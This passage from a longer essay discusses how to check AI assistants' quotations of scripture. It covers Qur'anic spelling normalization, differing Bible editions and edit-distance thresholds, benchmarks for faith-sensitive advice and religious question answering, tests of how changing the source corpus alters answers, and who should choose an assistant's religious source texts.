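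Elnawasany (2026), in *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator*, traces much of the trouble to one character, a small alef written above the line to show a long vowel. Standard spelling usually replaces it with a full-sized alef but sometimes omits it, so no single rule works. One common function leaves the small alef in place. Two others delete it, which gives the correct standard spelling for only 359 of the 2,290 affected words.

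Elnawasany aligned the two spellings of all 6,236 verses and published a list of the 2,290 word pairs. Applying the list and some further rules makes 90.9% of verses identical in both spellings, but the other 567 still differ. If a checker applied these conversions but stored only one spelling, about one verse in eleven would fail an exact match when a model quoted it perfectly in the other. Storing both spellings and accepting either would avoid most of these false alarms.

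Normalizing too much causes the opposite error. In the Qur'an's opening chapter, the Hafs reading has "master" where the Warsh reading has "king". In Uthmani spelling, the two words have the same three full-sized letters, and a small alef marks the Hafs word as "master". A tool that deletes the small alef along with the vowel marks turns both words into the same string. The checker would then accept a Warsh quotation as Hafs, or the reverse, without warning. Elnawasany's list should preserve the difference, because it spells "master" with a full alef.

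When ElKoumy and colleagues removed vowel marks, their best verifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 87% on the development data. An operator should therefore first check for a match with the marks included, then without them, and treat a match found only without them as a possible variant or error.

### Near matches and risky corrections

An exact search is fast and needs no language model. Al Adel and colleagues stored a short digital fingerprint of every verse and hadith so their system could recognise an exact quotation at once. Only quotations that failed this check went on to slower searches for shared groups of letters, similar meaning and small spelling differences. The system judged 88.60% of quotations correctly.

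ElKoumy and colleagues did slightly better at 89.82%, using keyword-style searches to find likely sources and GPT-4o to compare them with the quotation. Their prompt required a word-for-word match for the Qur'an and allowed small variations for hadiths. GPT-4o rarely rejected a genuine quotation but sometimes accepted near-copies. The rates they report for their development data imply that it accepted roughly a fifth of the faulty quotations, and that Gemma 4B, a much smaller model, accepted about three-quarters. Ordinary software can compare two verses word by word without such mistakes, so a language model shouldn't make the final decision about exact wording.

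Ordinary software can also make mistakes if it defines an exact match too loosely. Elnawasany built a program that checks recitations of the Qur'an from a transcript of the speech. It passed 122 of 124 tests, and both failures involved the start of chapter 112, "Say: He is God, One". The test replaced *ahad* with *wahid*, another word for "one". The first stage of the search looked only for a verse containing every word. All the words of the altered opening occur somewhere in verse 6:19, so the program chose that verse over 112:1, which differed by only one word. For printed quotations, an exact match should require the same words in the same order with nothing between them.

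A short quotation may match more than one verse. Elnawasany counted 1,030 verses, 16.5% of the Qur'an, that share their first four words with at least one other verse. Eighty-eight verses begin "O you who believe". The checker needs the citation or more of the text to tell them apart.

Correction was the weakest step. The layered search that Al Adel and colleagues built gave the right result for 66.56% of faulty quotations, and GPT-5 with access to the texts and a code tool did so for 61.04%. A wrong correction is arguably worse than the original error, because it replaces a questionable quotation with real scripture from the wrong passage. Software should correct a quotation automatically only when the closest passage is also the one cited in the answer and no other passage is nearly as close.

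In other cases, the assistant can decline to quote. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, combine the verdicts of seven model runs on each quotation and withhold a decision when the verdicts differ too much. This is sensible for damaged or partial quotations, although models can all make the same mistake. If the assistant only removes the quotation marks from an invented verse, it still claims that scripture teaches what the verse said.

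Correcting a quotation may make the sentence around it wrong. If an answer misquotes a word and draws a conclusion from it, the corrected quotation will contradict the conclusion. After correcting a quotation, the software therefore has to check again whether the passage supports the statement.

Hadiths have more parts that can be wrong, because they normally consist of the reported words and a chain of the people who passed them on. A model may attach a genuine saying to the wrong chain or collection. *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, IslamicEval's announcement of the 2026 competition, treats the verse, the hadith's text, its chain and its claimed source as separate items to check. It adds a task on relevance, since an authentic quotation can be unrelated to the question.

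### One verse in two editions

All of this depends on the checker having the right text to compare with, because a quotation from a contested text can be accurate in one edition but not in another.

The King James Version introduces the prophecy in Mark 1:2 with "As it is written in the prophets", following most later Greek manuscripts. The American Standard Version of 1901 follows other manuscripts and has "Even as it is written in Isaiah the prophet". A model that quotes either version accurately has made no mistake.

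Many checkers measure how far a quotation is from the stored text by its edit distance. At the level of words, this is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. A program can calculate it from shorter pieces of the two texts. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first *i* words of one and the first *j* words of the other, then:

d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

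Here *c* is 0 if word *i* of the first text is the same as word *j* of the second, and 1 if it is different. The distance from an empty text to one of *n* words is *n*. For the disputed phrase, the calculation fills this grid:

| | (empty) | in | Isaiah | the | prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| prophets | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

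The bottom right corner gives the distance, which is 2. One edit inserts "Isaiah" and the other replaces "prophets" with "prophet".

The whole verse has 22 words in each edition. Apart from the disputed phrase, the American Standard Version adds "Even" at the beginning, changes "which" to "who", and drops "before thee" at the end. These four edits bring the total to six, or 27% of the verse.

Suppose a model produces one of four quotations. Two are the genuine texts. The third blends them by putting "in Isaiah the prophet" in an otherwise King James verse. The fourth is the same blend with the wrong prophet, Jeremiah.

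| Quotation | Edits from the King James | Edits from the American Standard |
|---|---|---|
| King James wording | 0 | 6 (27%) |
| American Standard wording | 6 (27%) | 0 |
| King James with "in Isaiah the prophet" | 2 (9%) | 4 (18%) |
| King James with "in Jeremiah the prophet" | 2 (9%) | 5 (23%) |

If the checker holds only the King James Version and accepts any quotation within 10% of it, it will reject the genuine American Standard verse and accept the one that names Jeremiah. If it also labels every rejected quotation "fabricated", it will wrongly report that the assistant invented a verse that millions of people have in their Bibles.

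Raising the limit to 28% accepts the American Standard verse, but also accepts errors such as "Thou shalt commit adultery," which differs from the five-word commandment by one word, or 20%. Lowering the limit to 5% catches the Jeremiah error but still rejects the American Standard verse. With only the King James text stored, no limit can accept the American Standard verse and reject the Jeremiah error, because the error is closer to the King James wording.

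Generous error limits make sense for other purposes, such as recitation practice. Elnawasany's checker treats an error rate of up to 10% as minor. A person practising recitation will hear the correction and try again, but a reader of a printed quotation won't be corrected.

### Checking against named editions

The checker should instead compare the quotation with each stored edition separately and accept it only if it matches one of them exactly after careful normalizing. It should use near matches only to find the passage. In the example, both genuine verses pass, and the blend and the Jeremiah version fail.

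The checker also has to compare the edition that matches the quotation with the one named in the answer. If an answer labels the American Standard wording "King James Version", the quotation is genuine but the label is wrong, and the software can correct it. If the assistant serves a church that reads the King James, it should replace the words instead, and then check any sentence that says Mark names Isaiah.

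Without the comparison of labels, the check would gradually weaken as editions were added, because a misquotation of one translation may happen to match another. The labels also need to specify the edition. The NIV of 1984 begins Mark 1:2 with "It is written" and the 2011 revision with "as it is written", so "NIV" without a year doesn't identify the wording.

The same approach works for hadiths, which often survive in several accepted wordings. Bukhari's collection, for example, has the Prophet say in one place that actions depend on "intentions" and in another on "intention". ElKoumy and colleagues let their verifier accept small differences, but such a verifier may also accept a model's errors. If the operator stores each wording as a separate text, the checker can require an exact match with one of them.

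A checker can verify quotations only against the texts it has. According to IslamicEval (2025), participants in the competition had to use the Qur'an in Uthmani script and the six main Sunni hadith collections as their references. An accurate quotation from *al-Kafi*, a Shia collection, would count as wrong if it appeared in none of the six. That rule is fair for a competition, which needs a fixed answer key. A working assistant should instead say "not found in these editions" and name them, because a search of six Sunni collections can't establish that a quotation from a Shia source is fabricated.

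### Inserting the stored text

The surest way to avoid misquotation is to have software insert quotations instead of having the model write them. The model writes a reference, such as `QUOTE(Mark 1:2, American Standard Version)`, and the software replaces it with the stored text. The model still chooses the passage and writes the explanation, but it cannot blend translations or drop a word from the quotation.

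The nearest published evidence is a result that Alghifari and colleagues call preliminary. They gave small models a tool for fetching verses from a database, and accuracy rose above 95%, whereas most small open models had scored less than 1% from memory. A model that fetches the right verse may still retype it incorrectly, but having software paste the text directly removes that risk.

YouVersion goes further in its own app. *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* describes how AI helps find suitable verses for someone seeking, for example, comfort in grief, and the app then shows the Bible text without a generated answer. The user gets accurate scripture but no explanation. That may suit an app whose users, Gruenewald says, tend to give its statements spiritual authority, but it won't help a student who wants to know why two Bibles differ.

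Insertion can still put the wrong passage in an answer. If the model had given the reference Qur'an 2:62 instead of 2:256, the software would have printed the exact text of the wrong verse. Inserted text therefore needs the same support check as any other citation, and the software should reject references that don't exist rather than choose the nearest verse.

An answer about Mark 1:2 may need only the phrase "as it is written in Isaiah the prophet", and printing whole verses every time makes for clumsy reading. For a partial quotation, the model can give the first and last few words, and the software can copy everything between them from the stored text. If the software can't find those words in the named edition, it should insert the full verse. This is easier than having the model give word positions, here words 2 to 9, because models are unreliable at counting.

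The operator still has to run the checker on the finished answer, because the model may type a familiar line from memory in the sentence after an inserted quotation. Insertion leaves less to check, since the software records where it inserted quotations and any other words presented as scripture came from the model. If the assistant should quote only by reference, the simplest policy is to have the model rewrite those sentences to use a reference or drop the quotation.

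Copying may be good enough where the model is strong, the texts are unfamiliar to it and a checker catches the rare slip. Insertion is worth the extra work for scriptures, treaties and laws, where a dispute can be about a single word. It also makes changing editions simpler. If a church moves from the King James to another translation, the operator changes one setting, and the model's memory of the old wording doesn't affect the quotations. The model still writes the explanations around them, so an answer could quote "in Isaiah the prophet" from the new edition and then discuss "the prophets" from the old one.

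## Testing the assistant and publishing its source choices

Operators usually test an assistant with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. But whoever wrote the key also had to choose source texts, so a high score can mean only that the assistant and the benchmark rely on the same texts.

As with the translations of Galen, the choice of reference translation can affect a score. In *PaliBench*, Metzger and Phophichit (2026) had ten models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali and compared the results with published translations by three monks, Bodhi, Sujato and Thanissaro. Translators disagree about important terms such as *dukkha*, which can be "suffering", "stress" or "unsatisfactoriness". Eight of the models came closest to Bodhi's version on 63–74% of passages, while Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to Sujato's most often (48.6%). Scoring against Bodhi's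 translation alone would probably have favoured those eight models, and scoring against Sujato's alone would have favoured Claude. Bodhi's versions are also nearest the average of the three, so a model can resemble them without having learned from them.

### A separate key for each tradition

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's advice upholds the user's own faith. It covers eight traditions, one of them secular, and has a separate key for each. Each of the 555 scenarios is a personal decision, and its key cites the relevant passages from the tradition's texts and gives the direction that faithful advice should take. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, had to apply that key when scoring each conversation from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in the tradition would endorse).

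Five models gave advice without retrieval. They received either no information about the user's faith, one line naming it, or a one-page guide to good counsel in that tradition. The table shows the average scores after the user pushed back on the first answer.

| Tradition | Main source of the key | Faith not stated | Faith stated | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | *Dhammapada* | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
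| Secular | Western philosophy, no single book | +0.48 | +0.58 | +0.84 |
| Taoism | *Tao Te Ching* | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.87 |
| Judaism | *Mesillat Yesharim*, an ethical work of 1738 | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Eastern Christianity | Sayings of the Desert Fathers and Mothers | +0.09 | +0.62 | +0.91 |
| Protestantism | The 66-book Protestant Bible | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Roman Catholicism | Catechism of the Catholic Church | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
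| Sunni Islam | *Riyad al-Salihin*, a 13th-century hadith compilation | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |

Naming the user's faith raised the score for every tradition, so the models could often give advice that fitted the tradition but didn't do so unprompted. About one in six good first answers got worse after the user pushed back, even when the model had been told the user's faith.

In one scenario, a Catholic has to decide about assisted dying for a terminally ill father. GPT-5.6 Terra, told that the user was Catholic, first rejected assisted dying and suggested palliative care and a priest, which scored +1. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it did, and gave great weight to the father's own choice. That answer scored −1 because the key measures advice against the tradition's texts, not the user's wishes at that moment. Someone who puts user choice first could argue that the model did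 what the user asked.

Others might also have chosen different sources from those in the table. For Judaism, the researchers considered the *Shulhan Arukh*, the standard code of Jewish law, but rejected it because it couldn't give accurate rulings without its commentaries and would turn every dilemma into a legal question. That is a good reason, but a key based on legal sources might have produced different scores. There is also no key for Shia Islam.

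The scores with the guide may be too high, because the judges had the same guide and may partly have rewarded models for matching it. The lower Catholic and Sunni scores could also mean that those keys are stricter, as Kadous and colleagues acknowledge. No humans scored the answers. Team members audited three of the eight keys on a sample of ten scenarios each.

### What happens to divisive questions

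Protestants share a Bible but interpret it by different standards. The *FaithfulBench* team first wrote 100 scenarios for six denominational families, with one guide for all of them. With it, the average score was +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on Methodist ones. The test was mostly measuring how closely each denomination resembled the guide, so the team dropped it.

The researchers then produced seven answers to each of 50 everyday pastoral questions, one for each tradition: Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist. Each answer drew only on texts that its tradition considers authoritative. On 78% of the questions, all seven gave the same practical advice. They differed in emphasis on 6% and in substance on 16%, mainly over the use of force, oaths, bodily and calendar rules, money and households.

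The 78% is encouraging, but models from one family wrote and compared all the answers. That family's tendencies may have made the answers more alike than advice from seven pastors would be. A different set of 50 questions could also give a different figure.

The benchmark uses 36 of the 39 questions with matching advice, omitting one that no tradition addressed and two that divide mainline and evangelical Protestants. Leaving out divisive questions makes scoring fairer, because no model loses points for giving the wrong denomination's answer. But it also removes the questions for which the choice of sources matters most. Anabaptists traditionally refuse to swear oaths, and an assistant that told every Protestant to do the same would lose no points. For this reason, Kadous and colleagues call the Protestant score an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant.

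Benchmark designers can instead keep the divisive questions and report their scores separately, so that a single average doesn't hide differences between types of question. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) labels 120 Christian scenarios as creedal, comparative, specific to one tradition, or pastoral. Asking models to compare perspectives made almost no difference on creedal questions (84.8, against 84.5 without the instruction). On questions specific to one tradition, setting the model to the user's tradition worked best (91.2, against 87.8 with no setting).

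### Tests that let a model decline

A test can also keep disputed questions by accepting a different answer for each school. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 questions on worship and family life, each with an Arabic and an English answer for each of the four Sunni schools. One is about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, which the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe and the Hanafi and Maliki schools don't.

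In English, GPT-4o's answers were fully correct 56% of the time for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki. The researchers suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. Their answer key may also have contributed to the gap. They took it from one encyclopedia and corrected several entries, and because they knew the Hanafi school best, the key may be most reliable for that school. But the key has the same content in Arabic, where GPT-4o's gap was only four points (30% against 26%), so errors in the key probably don't explain most of the English gap.

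The researchers also asked three models 48 questions in each language, telling them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions in Arabic but only 20% in English. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45% of the answers wrong. When given a stricter prompt with more warnings, Fanar, an Arabic and English model, declined 4% of the English questions instead of 25%. These models are now old and were tested without retrieval. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a stricter instruction will make an assistant more careful, and should test the instruction in every language the assistant uses.

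*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, IslamicFaithQA. Its 3,810 questions, in Arabic and English, each have one short accepted answer. The researchers left disputed questions for future work. Another model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows three models' English results without retrieval. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

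| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 47.9% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 61% |
| ALLaM-7B | 32.8% | 63.7% | 3.5% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.0% | 4.2% | 81.8% | 77% |

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining earns nothing:

score = correct − λ × incorrect

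Fanar ranks first if the penalty λ is below about 1.3, and Qwen ranks first if it is higher. Operators should choose λ before they see the results, preferably with the people a wrong answer would hurt.

Bhatia and colleagues then gave models a corpus of Qur'an verses. With ordinary retrieval, a model received the five closest verses once. With repeated retrieval, it could search again and read particular verses before answering. Repeated retrieval raised the share of correct answers from 38.85% to 48.90% for Qwen3-4B, which had also received extra training on Islamic material, and from 51.50% to 57.30% for Fanar-2-27B.

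In one case, Qwen3-4B was asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins. After one search, it confused dawn with sunrise. With repeated retrieval, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187. The average response time rose from about half a second to three and a half seconds.

The researchers describe 36 questions that the model answered correctly with repeated retrieval, after previously not attempting 24 of them and getting 12 wrong. They don't say how many answers went from right to wrong, or how often the models with retrieval declined to answer. The corpus contained only the Qur'an, but about 44% of the questions concern inheritance law or jurisprudence, which rely heavily on other texts. The model that marked the answers agreed with human markers on 79% of a sample of 200.

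Fanar-Sadiq's score of 65.4% also comes from this benchmark. The baseline scores Abbas and colleagues report match the Arabic results here, so it is probably fairer to compare that 65.4% with Fanar-2-27B's 54.4% in Arabic than with its 57.30% average across both languages.

### Swapping one part of the corpus

An operator can measure how much its choice of sources matters by changing one element of the corpus, such as the canon, an edition or a translation, and asking the same questions again. The test has to allow for some answers changing anyway, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way.

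*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) measured how a change of corpus affects an assistant's answers. The experiment enlarged a collection of web pages sevenfold, kept the model and instructions the same, and asked each question twice with each corpus. Across 400 questions, answers from different corpora disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for answers from the same corpus, so the change of corpus accounted for about 10 percentage points of disagreement. A rerun of 100 questions with a second model put that figure at 8.75 points, with a 95% interval of 4.00 to 14.25. In the main experiment, measured accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

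Any team can adapt this method:

1. Write the questions with people from each affected community, and fix the list before testing.
2. Make two copies of the corpus that differ in one element. Keep the model, the instructions and the search settings the same.
3. Ask every question twice with each copy, in a new conversation each time, and save the retrieved passages.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which copy produced which answer compare them. Two answers differ in substance if they would lead a user to believe or do something different.
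5. Subtract the disagreement within each copy from the disagreement between copies.
6. Give the answers that changed to readers from each affected community.

Suppose a team asks an assistant 100 questions about Christian belief and practice, twice each with a Protestant Bible as the source and then twice each with a Catholic one. The four answers to each question allow four comparisons between the two Bibles and one within each. The numbers below are invented.

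| Pattern of the four answers | Questions | Differ between corpora | Differ within a corpus | Difference per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 82 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Each corpus is consistent, but the two disagree | 10 | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| One answer differs from the other three | 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Each corpus gives both of two answers | 2 | 50% | 100% | −0.5 |
| **Average over all 100** | | **14%** | **5%** | **+0.09** |

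The share of answers that changed was therefore 9 percentage points higher with the swap than with repetition. A team that asked each question only once per corpus would expect 14 changes and might attribute all of them to the canon.

With only 100 questions, this estimate is rough. If *s* is the standard deviation of the 100 per-question differences, here about 0.31, then an approximate 95% interval is:

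0.09 ± 1.96 × *s* / √100 = 0.09 ± 0.06

The true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. With 400 questions, the range would be half as wide. Even if none of the 100 answers had changed, the true rate of change could still be about 3%.

The interval doesn't account for how the team chose the questions. A list of known disputes will produce many more changes than a sample of users' usual questions, so the team should test both and report the results separately.

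The team then gives the ten questions whose answers changed consistently, along with both answers to each, to several Catholic and several Protestant readers, who judge whether each answer is accurate and treats their community fairly. Suppose both groups accept both answers to four of the questions. The team can leave those alone. On five more, including prayer for the dead, each group accepts only the answer from its own Bible. The assistant should attribute those answers to a tradition or ask which tradition the user wants. On the last question, both groups reject the Catholic corpus's answer because the model misread a passage, an ordinary error the team can fix.

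The 95% interval for five contested questions in 100 is also wide, at roughly 2% to 11%. The team should have several people read each answer and report how their judgments split, since a majority vote could hide a minority within a community. In the Icelandic review of web sources, most of the flags came from only one person.

An answer that stays the same may mean that the assistant described both canons fairly each time, or that it answered from memory and ignored the corpus. The saved passages help distinguish the two. If an answer describes 2 Maccabees when the model received only Protestant texts, the model was using its memory.

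### What a public statement of sources should contain

Users can't run these tests themselves, so the operator should publish its choices and the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal for datasheets, documents that would accompany every dataset and explain its purpose, contents, collection, intended uses and maintenance. A statement of sources can follow this model but should say more about what the operator left out and who disagreed. Here is an example for an imaginary public library's Bible assistant:

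| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Works included | The 73 books of the Catholic Bible, which include all 66 in Protestant Bibles |
| Works excluded, and why | Books found in Orthodox but not Catholic Bibles, such as 3 Maccabees, because the library has no Orthodox reviewer yet |
| Translations and editions | American Standard Version (1901); Jewish Publication Society (1917); Douay-Rheims, 1899 American edition, for the books the other two lack |
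| Changes to the files | Modernised punctuation; marginal notes kept |
| Who decided | The head of reference services, with four named advisers. One adviser objected to using the Douay-Rheims, and the reasons are attached |
| How answers show disputes | They name the churches that accept a disputed book, and add a note where a variant or translation affects meaning |
| Test results | Replacing the Catholic canon with the Protestant one changed answers by 9 points more than repetition did (95% interval 3 to 15, 100 questions) |
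| Version history | Version 1.3, 2 November 2026: corrected the note on Mark 16:9–20 after a reader's objection. Earlier versions remain available |
| Objections | A web form and a postal address. Someone who didn't make the original decision replies within 30 days, and the library publishes the objection and the reply |

The entry on excluded works is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful, because users can't notice that a book is missing if they have never heard of it. Operators should give the real reason for each exclusion, even if it is only that a licence cost too much.

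Operators have to build the version history themselves because, as Sulpovar and colleagues point out, standard retrieval has no built-in way to record which version of a document informed an answer. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a possible design for CERN, the physics laboratory. Experts would give each document a period of validity and retire or label outdated procedures. The software would search dated snapshots of the collection and show staff which version of each passage it used in an answer. A library with a similar record could tell a user why last month's answer was different.

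Giving people a way to object can improve the sources as well as the operator's reputation. The reviewer of *FaithfulBench*'s Jewish material corrected its guide and the keys for four scenarios. The team recorded the changes and credited the reviewer. The average scores hardly moved, but the corrected keys are fairer to the tradition.

Publishing the assistant's instructions, as Kadous and colleagues did with Ansari's system prompt, is also worthwhile. Most users won't read the instructions or the statement of source choices, so each answer should briefly name its canon and translation and link to the full statement. The statement can't cover everything that shapes an answer, because the operator usually doesn't know which texts the base model was trained on.

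### Who should decide

*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) divides Islamic chatbots into state-backed, commercial and grassroots systems, and asks whether relying on them will erode the role of the *ulama*, Islam's religious scholars. The answer depends partly on who chooses the chatbots' source texts.

When developers choose the sources, they understand the system and can fix errors quickly, and users know whom to blame. But skill with software doesn't give them the authority to decide which books are scripture. A company also has reasons to prefer texts that are free, easy to process or popular with its largest group of customers. If it chooses badly, a small community may have no practical way to make it change its choice.

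Community scholars know the texts, and their communities already recognise their authority, but it is hard to decide which scholars to ask. The *FaithfulBench* team checked its Protestant questions against two evangelical statements of belief, and its own reviewer objected that mainline Protestants wouldn't accept these as representative. Scholars may also exclude dissenters within their own tradition or favour sources that protect their own authority. A consortium of several institutions, such as CEFE-AI, reduces this risk. Wingate and colleagues report that its member universities contribute questions and marking schemes. But even a broad consortium leaves out communities that have no university.

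When the assistant is a public service, there is a strong argument for having a public body choose its sources, because the body can consult openly and citizens can challenge its decisions. But a government may be a party to the dispute, as with the Treaty of Waitangi. When the texts are religious, a state that picks the canon is also deciding what counts as a religion's teaching, which many believers and secular citizens would say is not the state's role.

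Dividing the decision among these groups makes more sense than giving all of it to one. Scholars from each community should choose the works, editions and translations that represent that community, and where they can't agree, the corpus should include both choices and name the scholars who made each. The operator should decide which communities the assistant serves, publish the statement and answer for the result. A public body can require such statements from every operator and hear appeals about its own services, but it shouldn't choose a religion's texts.

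This division works least well for communities with few scholars or little money, because reviewing a corpus takes time that volunteers may not have. Operators should pay reviewers, and say in the statement that they did. If an operator can't find anyone to speak for a tradition, it is better to list that tradition as not covered than to choose its texts without asking.
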